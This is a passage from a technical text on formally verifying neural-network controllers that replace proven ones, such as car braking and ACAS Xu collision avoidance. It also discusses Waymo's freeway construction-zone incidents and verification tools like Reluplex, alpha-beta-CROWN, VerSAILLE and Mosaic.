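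Missed alarms are harder to control. Let R be the set of images that the detector accepts, P(R) the share of familiar images in it, and Q(R) the share of some unfamiliar kind, such as images in fog. The false-alarm rate is 1 − P(R) and the miss rate is Q(R), so their sum is 1 − (P(R) − Q(R)). The largest value that the difference P(R) − Q(R) can take, over all possible sets R, is called the total variation distance between P and Q. For every detector, therefore:

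false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.7 and the engineers allow 1% false alarms, the detector misses at least 29% of the unfamiliar images, whatever score it uses. A covered lens is easy to detect because its black images look unlike anything in the training set, but a lorry with a photograph of an open road on its rear doors is much harder to detect.

The calculation also assumes that engineers know which unfamiliar images to expect. If they don't, there is no general guarantee. If the detector accepts even one image that the network misreads, it would fail every time in a situation that always produced that image. Any guarantee about missed alarms must therefore be limited to specified changes, such as fog of a certain density.

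Even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would not check the precondition, because the contract concerns whether the command is safe, and resemblance to the training data is only indirect evidence of that. A network may handle an unfamiliar road well, and it may estimate a gap wrongly on a road that appears thousands of times in its training data.

### When the answer is "I do not know"

Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail or their uncertainty grows too large. If the old controller always returned a command, such a report breaks the exception rule.

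Liskov and Wing describe get′, an alternative to the bag's get method that also accepts an empty bag, in which case it signals "empty". Under a strict reading of the rules, neither method can replace the other, because get′ signals an exception that get never signals, and get does not accept an empty bag. Yet a program written for get would never trigger the new exception, because it never calls the method on an empty bag.

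The same distinction applies to the car. The old proof still holds if the network reports "unknown" only when the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance, because the proof never covered those cases. But it fails if a camera network reports "unknown" in fog with 14 m to go at 10 m/s, because the proof relies on a command there.

Engineers can redesign the loop to handle "unknown", and that may well be the best design, but the loop then has a new contract that permits "unknown" as an outcome. Suppose the loop responds to "unknown" by braking fully. This is safe if "unknown" arrives in place of a command, because the gap exceeds the stopping distance at the start of every round. But if the detector needs a full second of images before it can report "unknown", a car travelling at 10 m/s may coast 10 m in the meantime. It would then need a gap of 20 m instead of 10 m when the fog begins.

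If engineers change the contract openly, the old controller still satisfies the new one, because a controller may raise fewer exceptions than its contract lists. The manufacturer can therefore change the loop first, prove it safe and run it with the old controller, then install the network later. The engineers also need to check any other program that relies on the old contract. A network that always returned "unknown" would be safe but useless, so they must limit how often it may do so.

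A car on a freeway must have a safe response of its own before it asks a person for help, because getting an answer takes time. In an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said that Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they can't interpret a situation, but that the delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. If an answer took five seconds, a car at that speed would travel about 156 m while waiting, whereas braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 98 m.

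A controller must also respond correctly to the situations it recognizes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described a defect in which a car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Both changes openly narrow the precondition.

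### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (quoted in CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It cited three cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. These events happened on 5 and 6 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo, which reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone events, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less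 than humans*, 2026).

Waymo explained similar events from the spring in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, on six occasions in Phoenix, its cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the May events happened because the driving system had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone.

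The "and/or" joins two different failures. A car may have the wrong picture of the road because it does not recognize a closure, or it may recognize the closure but choose the wrong command, entering it to avoid something else. Waymo's June software update addressed both by improving recognition and giving construction zones more weight against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which is useful because an uncertain car can respond without either continuing as normal or giving up. Waymo did not name a neural network as the source of either failure.

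The DMV pointed out that the November events came after these corrections. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving there. This describes the failure but not its cause, so the spring reasons may or may not apply again. The autumn events are not evidence that an unfamiliar-input detector failed, or that the cars had one.

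As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. In contract terms, Waymo has strengthened the precondition, so the ride-planning software can no longer choose freeway routes that the cars previously accepted. The DMV will consider lifting its order once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

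## Copying the old controller exactly or approximately

The strictest postcondition an engineer can set for a learned controller is that it must issue the same commands as the old one. Let κ(x) be the old controller's command in state x, and N(x) the network's. The contract is then N(x) = κ(x) for every state the old precondition covers. A network that meets it needs no new safety proof, because the closed loop behaves exactly as before. It also keeps useful behaviour that nobody specified, such as full braking for an obstacle 8 m ahead.

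A network that outputs an acceleration will almost never match the old controller's value to the last decimal place, so exact copying is realistic only for controllers that choose from a short list of commands. Researchers have studied one such controller, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in great detail.

### Collision avoidance by table

ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise a manoeuvre when one comes too close. Its designers intend it to replace TCAS II, the current system, which often raises false alarms. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. Once a second, its horizontal part chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin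 and colleagues, 2020) models a weak turn as 1.5° per second and a strong turn as 3° per second.

The designers worked out the advice in advance with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. For a state s and an advisory a, the expected cost is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, which is very high for a near-collision, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum is over all next states s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. A computer calculates these costs before flight and stores them in tables. In the air, the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

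The tables are large because the state has seven parts: the previous advisory, the intruding aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, and the time τ until they lose vertical separation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid with 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values of τ. That makes 89,799,840 states for each of the five previous advisories, with a 944 MB table for each advisory. Clavière and colleagues put the storage at over 2 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) states that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run the system, while GE Aerospace's latest flight management computers have 512 MB.

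Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explored storing the tables in neural networks in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The best-known version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of τ. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, which gives it 13,305 parameters, or about 53 kB. Clavière and colleagues give about 3 MB for the whole set. They add that the networks alert the aircraft earlier than the tables do. Earlier alerts may well be an improvement, but each one is an error under the exact contract.

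### What average agreement hides

Boniol and colleagues took five of the 45 networks, one for each table, and compared each network's advisories with those of its table. They separated the states where the table advises "clear of conflict" from those where it requires a turn.

| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" states | Agreement on states that need a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
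| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single average over all states would hide the results in the right-hand column, because most states need no turn. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that the table advises "clear of conflict" 95% of the time at distances above 10,000 ft. If that share held everywhere, network 1 would agree with the table on 0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44 = 95.7% of all states. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would agree with it on 95%, though it would never advise a turn.

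The networks do worst at close range, partly because the advice there changes often from one state to the next. Damour and colleagues found that below 5,000 ft it was "clear of conflict" in 15% of cases, strong left in 38% and strong right in 36%. The costs also rise steeply there, from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance, and a small network smooths out such steps. At very short range the costs of different advisories are nearly equal, so a slight error in one can turn a left into a right.

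Not every disagreement between the networks and the tables is dangerous. Boniol and colleagues count a strong left in place of a weak left the same as a missing alert, and they count grid points rather than flights. Later changes to the tables may explain some of the mismatch, since the networks date from an early stage of ACAS Xu, but the networks are still not exact copies.

### Safety Nets

Damour and colleagues proposed to correct the disagreements individually instead of hoping that more training would remove them. Their design, the Safety Net, works as follows:

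1. Before deployment, engineers divide the input space into small pieces and compare the network's advisory with the table's in each.
2. Wherever the two differ, the engineers copy the table's entry into a store.
3. In flight, a short program first looks for the current state in the store.
4. If the state is there, the program returns the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

The network and the store together match the table however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the store larger, until in the extreme case it contains the whole table. General switching designs check during operation whether the learned controller can be trusted, whereas here the engineers decide this in advance for every state.

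A basic rule of machine learning is to test a network on data it has not seen, since memorizing the training data is normally a fault. The engineers break this rule here because the table lists every case that matters. They train and test on the whole table, and they want the network to memorize it.

Christensen and colleagues report the sizes from the original study alongside their own. Their systems, HCAS and VCAS, are simplified open-source versions of horizontal and vertical collision avoidance.

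| System | Networks | Store | Agreement before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damour and colleagues, layers of equal width | about 122 MB | 162 kB | 95.4% |
| Damour and colleagues, narrowing layers | about 218 MB | 39 kB | 95.8% |
| Christensen and colleagues, horizontal | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 99.65% |
| Christensen and colleagues, vertical | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 97.77% |

The network sizes in the first two rows, which come from Damour and colleagues, are probably not comparable with the others. They also give 150 MB for the 45 older networks, whose parameters need only 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

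The vertical store is much larger than the horizontal one mainly because the vertical system has more states. Its nine networks cover about 36.5 million grid points and err on 2.23% of them, which produces roughly 810,000 entries. The horizontal system has 2.15 million points and about 7,500 errors. Christensen and colleagues also store each vertical entry in about 280 bytes, although 17 would be enough. They estimate that a tighter format would shrink the whole vertical system from 222.83 MiB to about 20 MiB.

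Neither total predicts the size of a certified system. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s, and each of its networks covers 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each comparable part of the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion states.

### Agreement between the grid points

Real distances and angles fall between the values in the table. Suppose the table advises weak left at both 4,000 and 4,200 ft. A network can match the table at those two distances and still advise strong right at 4,100 ft.

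Damour and colleagues therefore checked whole regions. With τ at zero and both speeds fixed, they divided the space of distances, bearings and headings into 304,000 boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A box passes if every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it is one that the table gives at one of the corners. Where the corners have different advisories, the network may give any of them, so it need not match the table exactly.

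Checking a box requires a proof about infinitely many inputs. The team first used DeepPoly, a program that quickly computes outer limits on a network's outputs. A box passes if those limits leave only permitted advisories. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the limits may be too wide. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and slower, more exact solvers then ran for between 48 and 63 hours on the unknown boxes.

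Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, which lets them cover all values of τ in their systems. In flight, their program rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value before it consults the store or the network, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked. However, their grid has 41 bearings, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At 10,000 ft, that shifts the intruder's apparent position about 785 ft sideways, more than the 500 ft within which Clavière and colleagues count a collision. The original implementations interpolate the costs between grid points instead. The Safety Net therefore copies a rounded version of the table exactly, but the closed loop may behave differently from one that interpolates. Christensen and colleagues leave agreement over continuous regions to future work.

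### Exact compression without learning

If engineers can list every state to check a network, they can also compress the list itself. Boniol and colleagues did this with binary decision diagrams, which chip designers use to represent logical functions. A diagram tests one bit of the input at a time and stores identical branches only once. For example, the function that is true when x and y are both 1, or when y and z are both 1, has a full table of eight rows. A diagram that starts with y needs three tests. If y is 0, the answer is false. If y and x are both 1, it is true. Otherwise, it is true only if z is 1.

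An ACAS Xu state takes 30 bits. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches of the diagram are identical. Reordering the tests cut the diagram for the table that applies after a strong right turn from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The final diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, about 12 MB for all five, and Boniol and colleagues confirmed that the program matches every table entry. The networks are smaller, at about 0.5 MB per table, but they are wrong in many states. On four small processor boards, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds per decision and the networks 72 to 514. Both are fast enough for a system that decides once a second.

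Part of the saving comes from storing only the selected advisory and not the costs. This is a limitation when there are two intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the costs for both before it chooses. If the selected advisory is a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for the other, the two advisories alone are not enough to determine which turn is worse. In Liskov and Wing's terms, the table has one method that returns an advisory and another that returns costs, and the diagram replaces only the first. The networks of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, because they were also trained without the costs.

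With a single intruder, the diagrams remove most of the reason to use a network. They would not help with camera input, because nobody can list every possible image.

An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the original. Boniol and colleagues tested the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed and proved for some of the networks. Four of the ten fail in at least one of the five tables. Either those properties are too strict or the tables give poor advice in some states, and comparing a network with the tables cannot show which. Engineers can instead check a network's advice against a proof of what is safe, as researchers have done for vertical avoidance.

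### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights. Engineers usually measure how thorough testing is by the share of the code that the tests have run. That measure isn't useful for a network because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test can exercise every neuron.

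The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, generalizes to new inputs and is robust. Objective LM-04 calls for a numerical bound on generalization, but statistical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net achieves a bound of zero because the engineers have checked every grid point and no new inputs remain. The argument is sound for the rounded system, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the guidance, not an EASA ruling.

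The guidance is still changing. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists Issue 2 of its concept paper (March 2024) and a Proposed Issue 03 (3 June 2026). The new draft, which EASA opened to comments for ten weeks, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems with little human involvement. A separate November 2025 proposal would create EASA specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular domains.

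Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. It appears in earlier papers as AS6983 and is now numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International & EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

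The standard's first issue will cover only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, up to assurance level C. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. Since a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic, a network that gave such advice unaided would probably fall outside the first issue. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) nevertheless used ACAS Xu to try out the kind of argument the standard may require, in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*.

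The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. It objects that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. A pilot always decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function needs only level D.

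### A contract with room for error

For a controller like the car's, whose command is an acceleration, an approximate contract allows an error of up to ε:

|N(x) − κ(x)| ≤ ε for every state x that the old precondition covers

The engineer must then prove that the loop is safe for every command within ε of the old controller's, and that the network's commands stay within that bound.

Allowing for error in the command increases the gap the car needs. At 10 m/s, coasting requires a gap of 15 m. If the command can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s², the car may speed up slightly when it should coast. It then covers 5.06 m in the half second instead of 5 m, reaches 10.25 m/s and needs another 10.51 m to stop, so the required gap rises to 15.57 m. At 30 m/s, the same error adds 1.57 m to the gap.

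This calculation assumes that the car can still brake at the full 5 m/s² afterwards. If the network also issues the braking commands, and each can be 0.5 m/s² too weak, the engineer can count on only 4.5 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 11.11 m instead of 10 m, and coasting needs a gap of 16.74 m. The precondition changes too, because the loop is no longer safe at a gap of 10.5 m.

Hertneck, Köhler, Trimpe and Allgöwer applied this reasoning to predictive control in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018). They designed a predictive controller that respects its limits even if every command is off by up to a chosen amount, then trained a network to imitate it to within that amount. They checked the network on random samples, so their guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. Alsmeier and colleagues also start from a robust predictive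 controller for their chemical reactor.

The car also has a simpler option, because only errors in one direction are dangerous. Suppose the network's output is always within 0.5 m/s² of the old command. If the engineer subtracts 0.5 m/s² from that output and limits the result to no less than −5 m/s², the car never accelerates more or brakes less than it would under the old controller. The old envelope permits every harder braking command, so the original proof holds and the gap for coasting stays at 15 m. The correction can reduce the car's acceleration by up to 1 m/s². No such correction exists for an aircraft that must choose between left and right.

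### Bounding the error in every state

Training reduces the average squared error, which is a poor guide to the largest error. If a network matches the old controller exactly in 9,999 states and is wrong by 5 m/s² in one, its root-mean-square error is 0.05 m/s². That is a tenth of the error the contract allows, yet in the one bad state the network may coast where the old controller brakes fully.

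Tests on a grid can bound the error between test points if the engineers know how fast the commands can change. Suppose neither the old command nor the network's changes by more than 0.4 m/s² per metre of gap, and the largest error at test gaps spaced 1 m apart is 0.1 m/s². Every gap is within half a metre of a tested one, so each command differs by at most 0.2 m/s² from its value there. The error is then at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 m/s² everywhere. The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. The 6.4 million states that Alsmeier and colleagues computed would give only about 50 values of each of the reactor's four concentrations if they were spread over an even grid.

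A contract that requires the network's command to stay within a small ε of the old controller's fails where the old controller's command jumps. Suppose the old controller coasts above 15 m and brakes fully below. Most networks compute continuous functions, so near 15 m such a network's command must pass through the values between 0 and −5 m/s². Its error there reaches at least 2.5 m/s², however long it is trained. An engineer can avoid the problem by requiring only that the network stay within the envelope of permitted commands. If the network starts to brake at 17 m and reaches full braking by 15 m, it breaks the contract on ε but issues only permitted commands.

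Engineers face a similar task whenever they alter a network they have already approved, for instance by retraining it or storing its weights with fewer digits to fit a small processor. In its guidance, EASA asks for evidence that converting a model to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. Equivalence checking can supply this evidence. A verification program looks for the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|, over a region of inputs. If the networks issue advisories, it looks for any input on which their advisories differ.

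A program can bound how much two networks' commands differ over a region by feeding the same input to both within one calculation and following the difference from layer to layer. This works better than computing each network's range separately and comparing the two, which would make two identical networks whose commands vary between −1 and 1 seem to differ by as much as 2. If the bound is still too wide, the program can split the region and try again.

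### How small errors grow

Small errors in each command can add up. If a car accelerates by 0.5 m/s² too much for ten seconds, it ends up 5 m/s too fast and 25 m too far along. Feedback normally prevents this, but not in every loop. Suppose the loop multiplies any existing deviation by λ at each step and the network's error adds another 0.1 m. The deviation never exceeds 0.5 m if λ = 0.8, but it reaches 18.7 m after 20 steps if λ = 1.2. Whether a given ε is harmless therefore depends on the loop, and an engineer cannot determine it from the network alone.

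A large deviation from the old path can still be safe. The car may end up 25 m from where the old controller would have taken it and still be able to stop, if each command was in the envelope for the state the car was actually in. Deviation is more dangerous when the proof relies on the car following a particular path, such as the centre of a narrow lane.

A network trained to imitate the old controller can compound its own errors if its training data come only from the old controller's trips. Suppose the network errs in 1% of steps on familiar states, and a single error takes it into unfamiliar states, where it errs at every step. Over 100 steps it will make about 37 errors on average, instead of the one expected if it stayed in familiar states. Engineers can reduce the problem by letting the network drive in simulation, recording the states it reaches, and adding the old controller's commands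 for those states to the training data.

When the controller picks its command from a list, an error in the command cannot be small. An aircraft flying at 700 ft/s that makes a weak left turn for ten seconds moves about 910 ft to the left of its original course. If a tiny error in the estimated scores makes the network choose weak right instead, the aircraft ends up about 1,820 ft from where the table would have sent it. The wrong choice also affects the next second's advisory, because ACAS Xu selects its table or network according to the previous advisory.

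## Postconditions: proving that every command is permitted

When the old safety proof covers a whole control envelope, the postcondition is only that every command lies in the envelope, so a network does not have to copy the old controller. Engineers use a verification program to look for a counterexample, which is an input in a given region that makes the network issue a command outside the envelope. If the program proves that there is none, the postcondition holds for every input in the region, including untested ones.

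A program can do this because a trained network is a fixed formula. Most networks in this research consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Two units are enough for a controller that, at 10 m/s, starts to brake when the gap falls to 17 m and brakes fully from 15 m:

N(p) = −5 + 2.5 · ReLU(p − 15) − 2.5 · ReLU(p − 17)

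Suppose an engineer wants to prove that this network never accelerates at gaps between 10 and 20 m.

### Splitting a network into linear pieces

A ReLU unit is inactive when it outputs 0 and active when it passes on its sum. Once the program has fixed which units are active, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. The two-unit network has four combinations of active and inactive units.

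| First unit | Second unit | Gaps | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 10 to 15 m | −5 m/s² |
| Active | Inactive | 15 to 17 m | 2.5p − 42.5, which rises from −5 to 0 m/s² |
| Active | Active | 17 to 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| Inactive | Active | None | None |

The highest command in any row is 0, so the network never accelerates in this range.

A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The program starts with provisional values that may break the ReLU rule for some units and repairs them step by step. It splits a unit into its two cases only occasionally, when repairs are not enough. Katz and colleagues applied the method to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, and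 proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Earlier specialized tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

No such trick will make every query easy, because the problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that show why. Each encodes a logic puzzle as a network whose inputs stand for true (1) or false (0). For the condition "x or y or not z", a unit can compute ReLU(z − x − y), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If the network adds up one such unit per condition, the total is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. (Further units exclude inputs between 0 and 1.) A method that answered every network query in polynomial time would therefore also solve all these puzzles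 in polynomial time, and no known method does.

### Bounds in place of cases

A program can also calculate limits on the network's output without working through the cases. The simplest method tracks a range for each unit. Between 10 and 20 m, the first unit outputs between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3, so the command lies between −12.5 and 7.5 m/s². This range is correct but useless here, because the highest command is really 0. The upper limit is too high because the calculation combines the first unit's output at a gap of 20 m with the second unit's output at 17 m or less, and the gap can't have both values at once.

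Linear bound propagation keeps the gap p in the calculation. Over the whole range, the first unit's output is never above the line 0.5(p − 10), and the second's is never below 0.5(p − 17). When these lines replace the units, p cancels out and the command is at most 3.75 m/s². This bound is tighter but still doesn't prove the postcondition, so the program splits the range at 17 m and proves each part separately. Below 17 m, the second unit is inactive, and a flatter line for the first shows that the command is at most 0. Above 17 m, both units are active and the command is exactly 0.

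This saves nothing for two units but can save a great deal for a large network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool does this for arbitrary formulas, including ones that contain both a network and a model of the plant. The tool calculates a linear bound for each part of the input region and splits the parts where the bound is inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that it found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

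In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These include 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, each with a 116-second time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs on these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

### VerSAILLE: from single commands to the whole trip

A proof about a network's outputs does not by itself show that the car stays safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, makes this point about tools that examine a network in isolation. The missing part is an argument that connects each command to the motion that follows. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, takes that argument from the old proof:

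1. An engineer proves in differential dynamic logic that the envelope keeps the closed loop safe. The proof uses an invariant, which holds at the start of every round.
2. A procedure called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a monitor formula. This is an arithmetic condition on the current state and the new command, and if it is true, the envelope permits the command.
3. A verification program looks for a state inside the invariant where the network's command makes the monitor formula false.
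4. If the program proves that no such state exists, the old safety guarantee carries over to the loop with the network.

The last step is a theorem. Let g be the network. If "Invariant and not Monitor" has no solution for g, then

Init → [(g; Plant)\*] Safe

This is the theorem about the old controller with g in place of Ctrl, and it also has no time limit. A network can appear in such a formula because Teuber and colleagues define a program in the logic that behaves exactly like the network.

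The proof is by induction, like the half-second argument for the car. The system starts inside the invariant. Since the query has no solution, the envelope permits every command the network issues from inside the invariant. The old proof shows that a permitted command keeps the system safe and inside the invariant. In Liskov and Wing's terms, the query checks the permissive postcondition rule, with the invariant as the precondition.

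*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the method with a simple car. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and must maintain the invariant p > 0, where p is the car's position. The monitor formula requires p + Tv > 0. With T = 0.5 s and p = 2 m, the network may output −3 m/s, which leaves the car at 0.5 m, but not −5 m/s.

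The converse of the theorem is false, because a network can fail the query and still never crash. The invariant may contain states that this network never reaches, or the envelope may forbid some harmless commands. Engineers therefore have to examine the counterexamples, usually by simulating what happens after each one.

### The query for the braking car

For the car approaching the lorry, let B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s as before, and suppose the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and travels at up to 30 m/s. The network receives both the gap and the speed. The verification program looks for values of p and v such that

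- 0 ≤ v ≤ 30 and 10p > v², so the state is inside the invariant
- a = N(p, v), so a is the network's command

and at least one of the following is true:

- a < −5 or a > 2
- v + 0.5a ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0.5v + 0.125a + (v + 0.5a)²/10
- v + 0.5a < 0 and −2ap ≤ v²

The first alternative means that the car cannot carry out the command. The second means that the gap is too short for the command. The third is the separate rule for a car that comes to rest within the half second.

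The two-unit network satisfies the envelope at 10 m/s, but it does not take speed as an input. At 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, it tells the car to coast. This state is inside the invariant because the car needs only 40 m to stop, but the envelope permits coasting only when the gap is at least 50 m. The program could return p = 45, v = 20 as a counterexample. The danger is real in this case, because after half a second of coasting the car has 35 m left and still needs 40 m to stop. The engineer would have to retrain the network with speed as an input and run the query again.

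### How Mosaic handles curved conditions

This query contains squares and products, and it combines conditions with "and" and "or". The verification tools available to Teuber and colleagues accepted only linear conditions in a fixed arrangement, so the researchers developed Mosaic to translate queries like the car's into that form.

Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. For example, the line 2v − 10 touches the curve v²/10 at 10 m/s and is below it at every other speed, so the region p > 2v − 10 contains every state in which the car can still stop. Mosaic then cuts the inputs into pieces, each with its own list of forbidden outputs, and gives each piece to an existing tool. Grouping the forbidden outputs by piece avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For one aircraft network, writing out all the combinations of conditions could have produced 39 trillion queries,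 while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

The straight lines cause false alarms. At 12 m/s the line gives 14 m, but the car needs 14.4 m to stop, so a gap of 14.2 m falls inside the enlarged region even though the old proof never covered it. Every counterexample belongs to a region in which no unit switches between active and inactive, so the network is a single linear formula there. To remove the false alarms, Mosaic uses an arithmetic solver to compare this formula with the original curved conditions, with the network's few inputs as the only unknowns. With this check, Mosaic finds every counterexample and reports no false ones.

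The team tried the method on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLU units. In 87 seconds, their program found that about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe commands, some of which caused crashes in simulation. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. The new network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 (on a scale from 0 to 100), where an emergency brake could take over. They also tried four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time. Only one produced a result, which was that the car would be safe for 0.1 seconds from a region covering 0.009% of the states.

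### Vertical collision avoidance

The method's hardest test so far is the vertical version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 units and nine possible new advisories. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and its invariant from earlier work on ACAS X. They checked eight networks against intruders in level flight. The checks covered height differences of up to 8,000 ft, climb or descent rates of up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

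| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | 0 |
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
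| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

Each region is a part of the input space where the network is linear, and it can be very small, so the number of regions does not measure danger. The long times are for listing every region; the first counterexample appeared after 2 to 83 minutes.

In one counterexample, the network reverses an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more and advises a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. A near collision follows six seconds later. A rough calculation shows why a late reversal is risky. Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, and the pilot immediately accelerates downward at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the model's minimum for this advisory. Turning the climb into an equal descent takes about 4.7 seconds, so after six seconds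 the aircraft is only about 33 ft below where it started. If it had kept climbing, it would have been 150 ft above.

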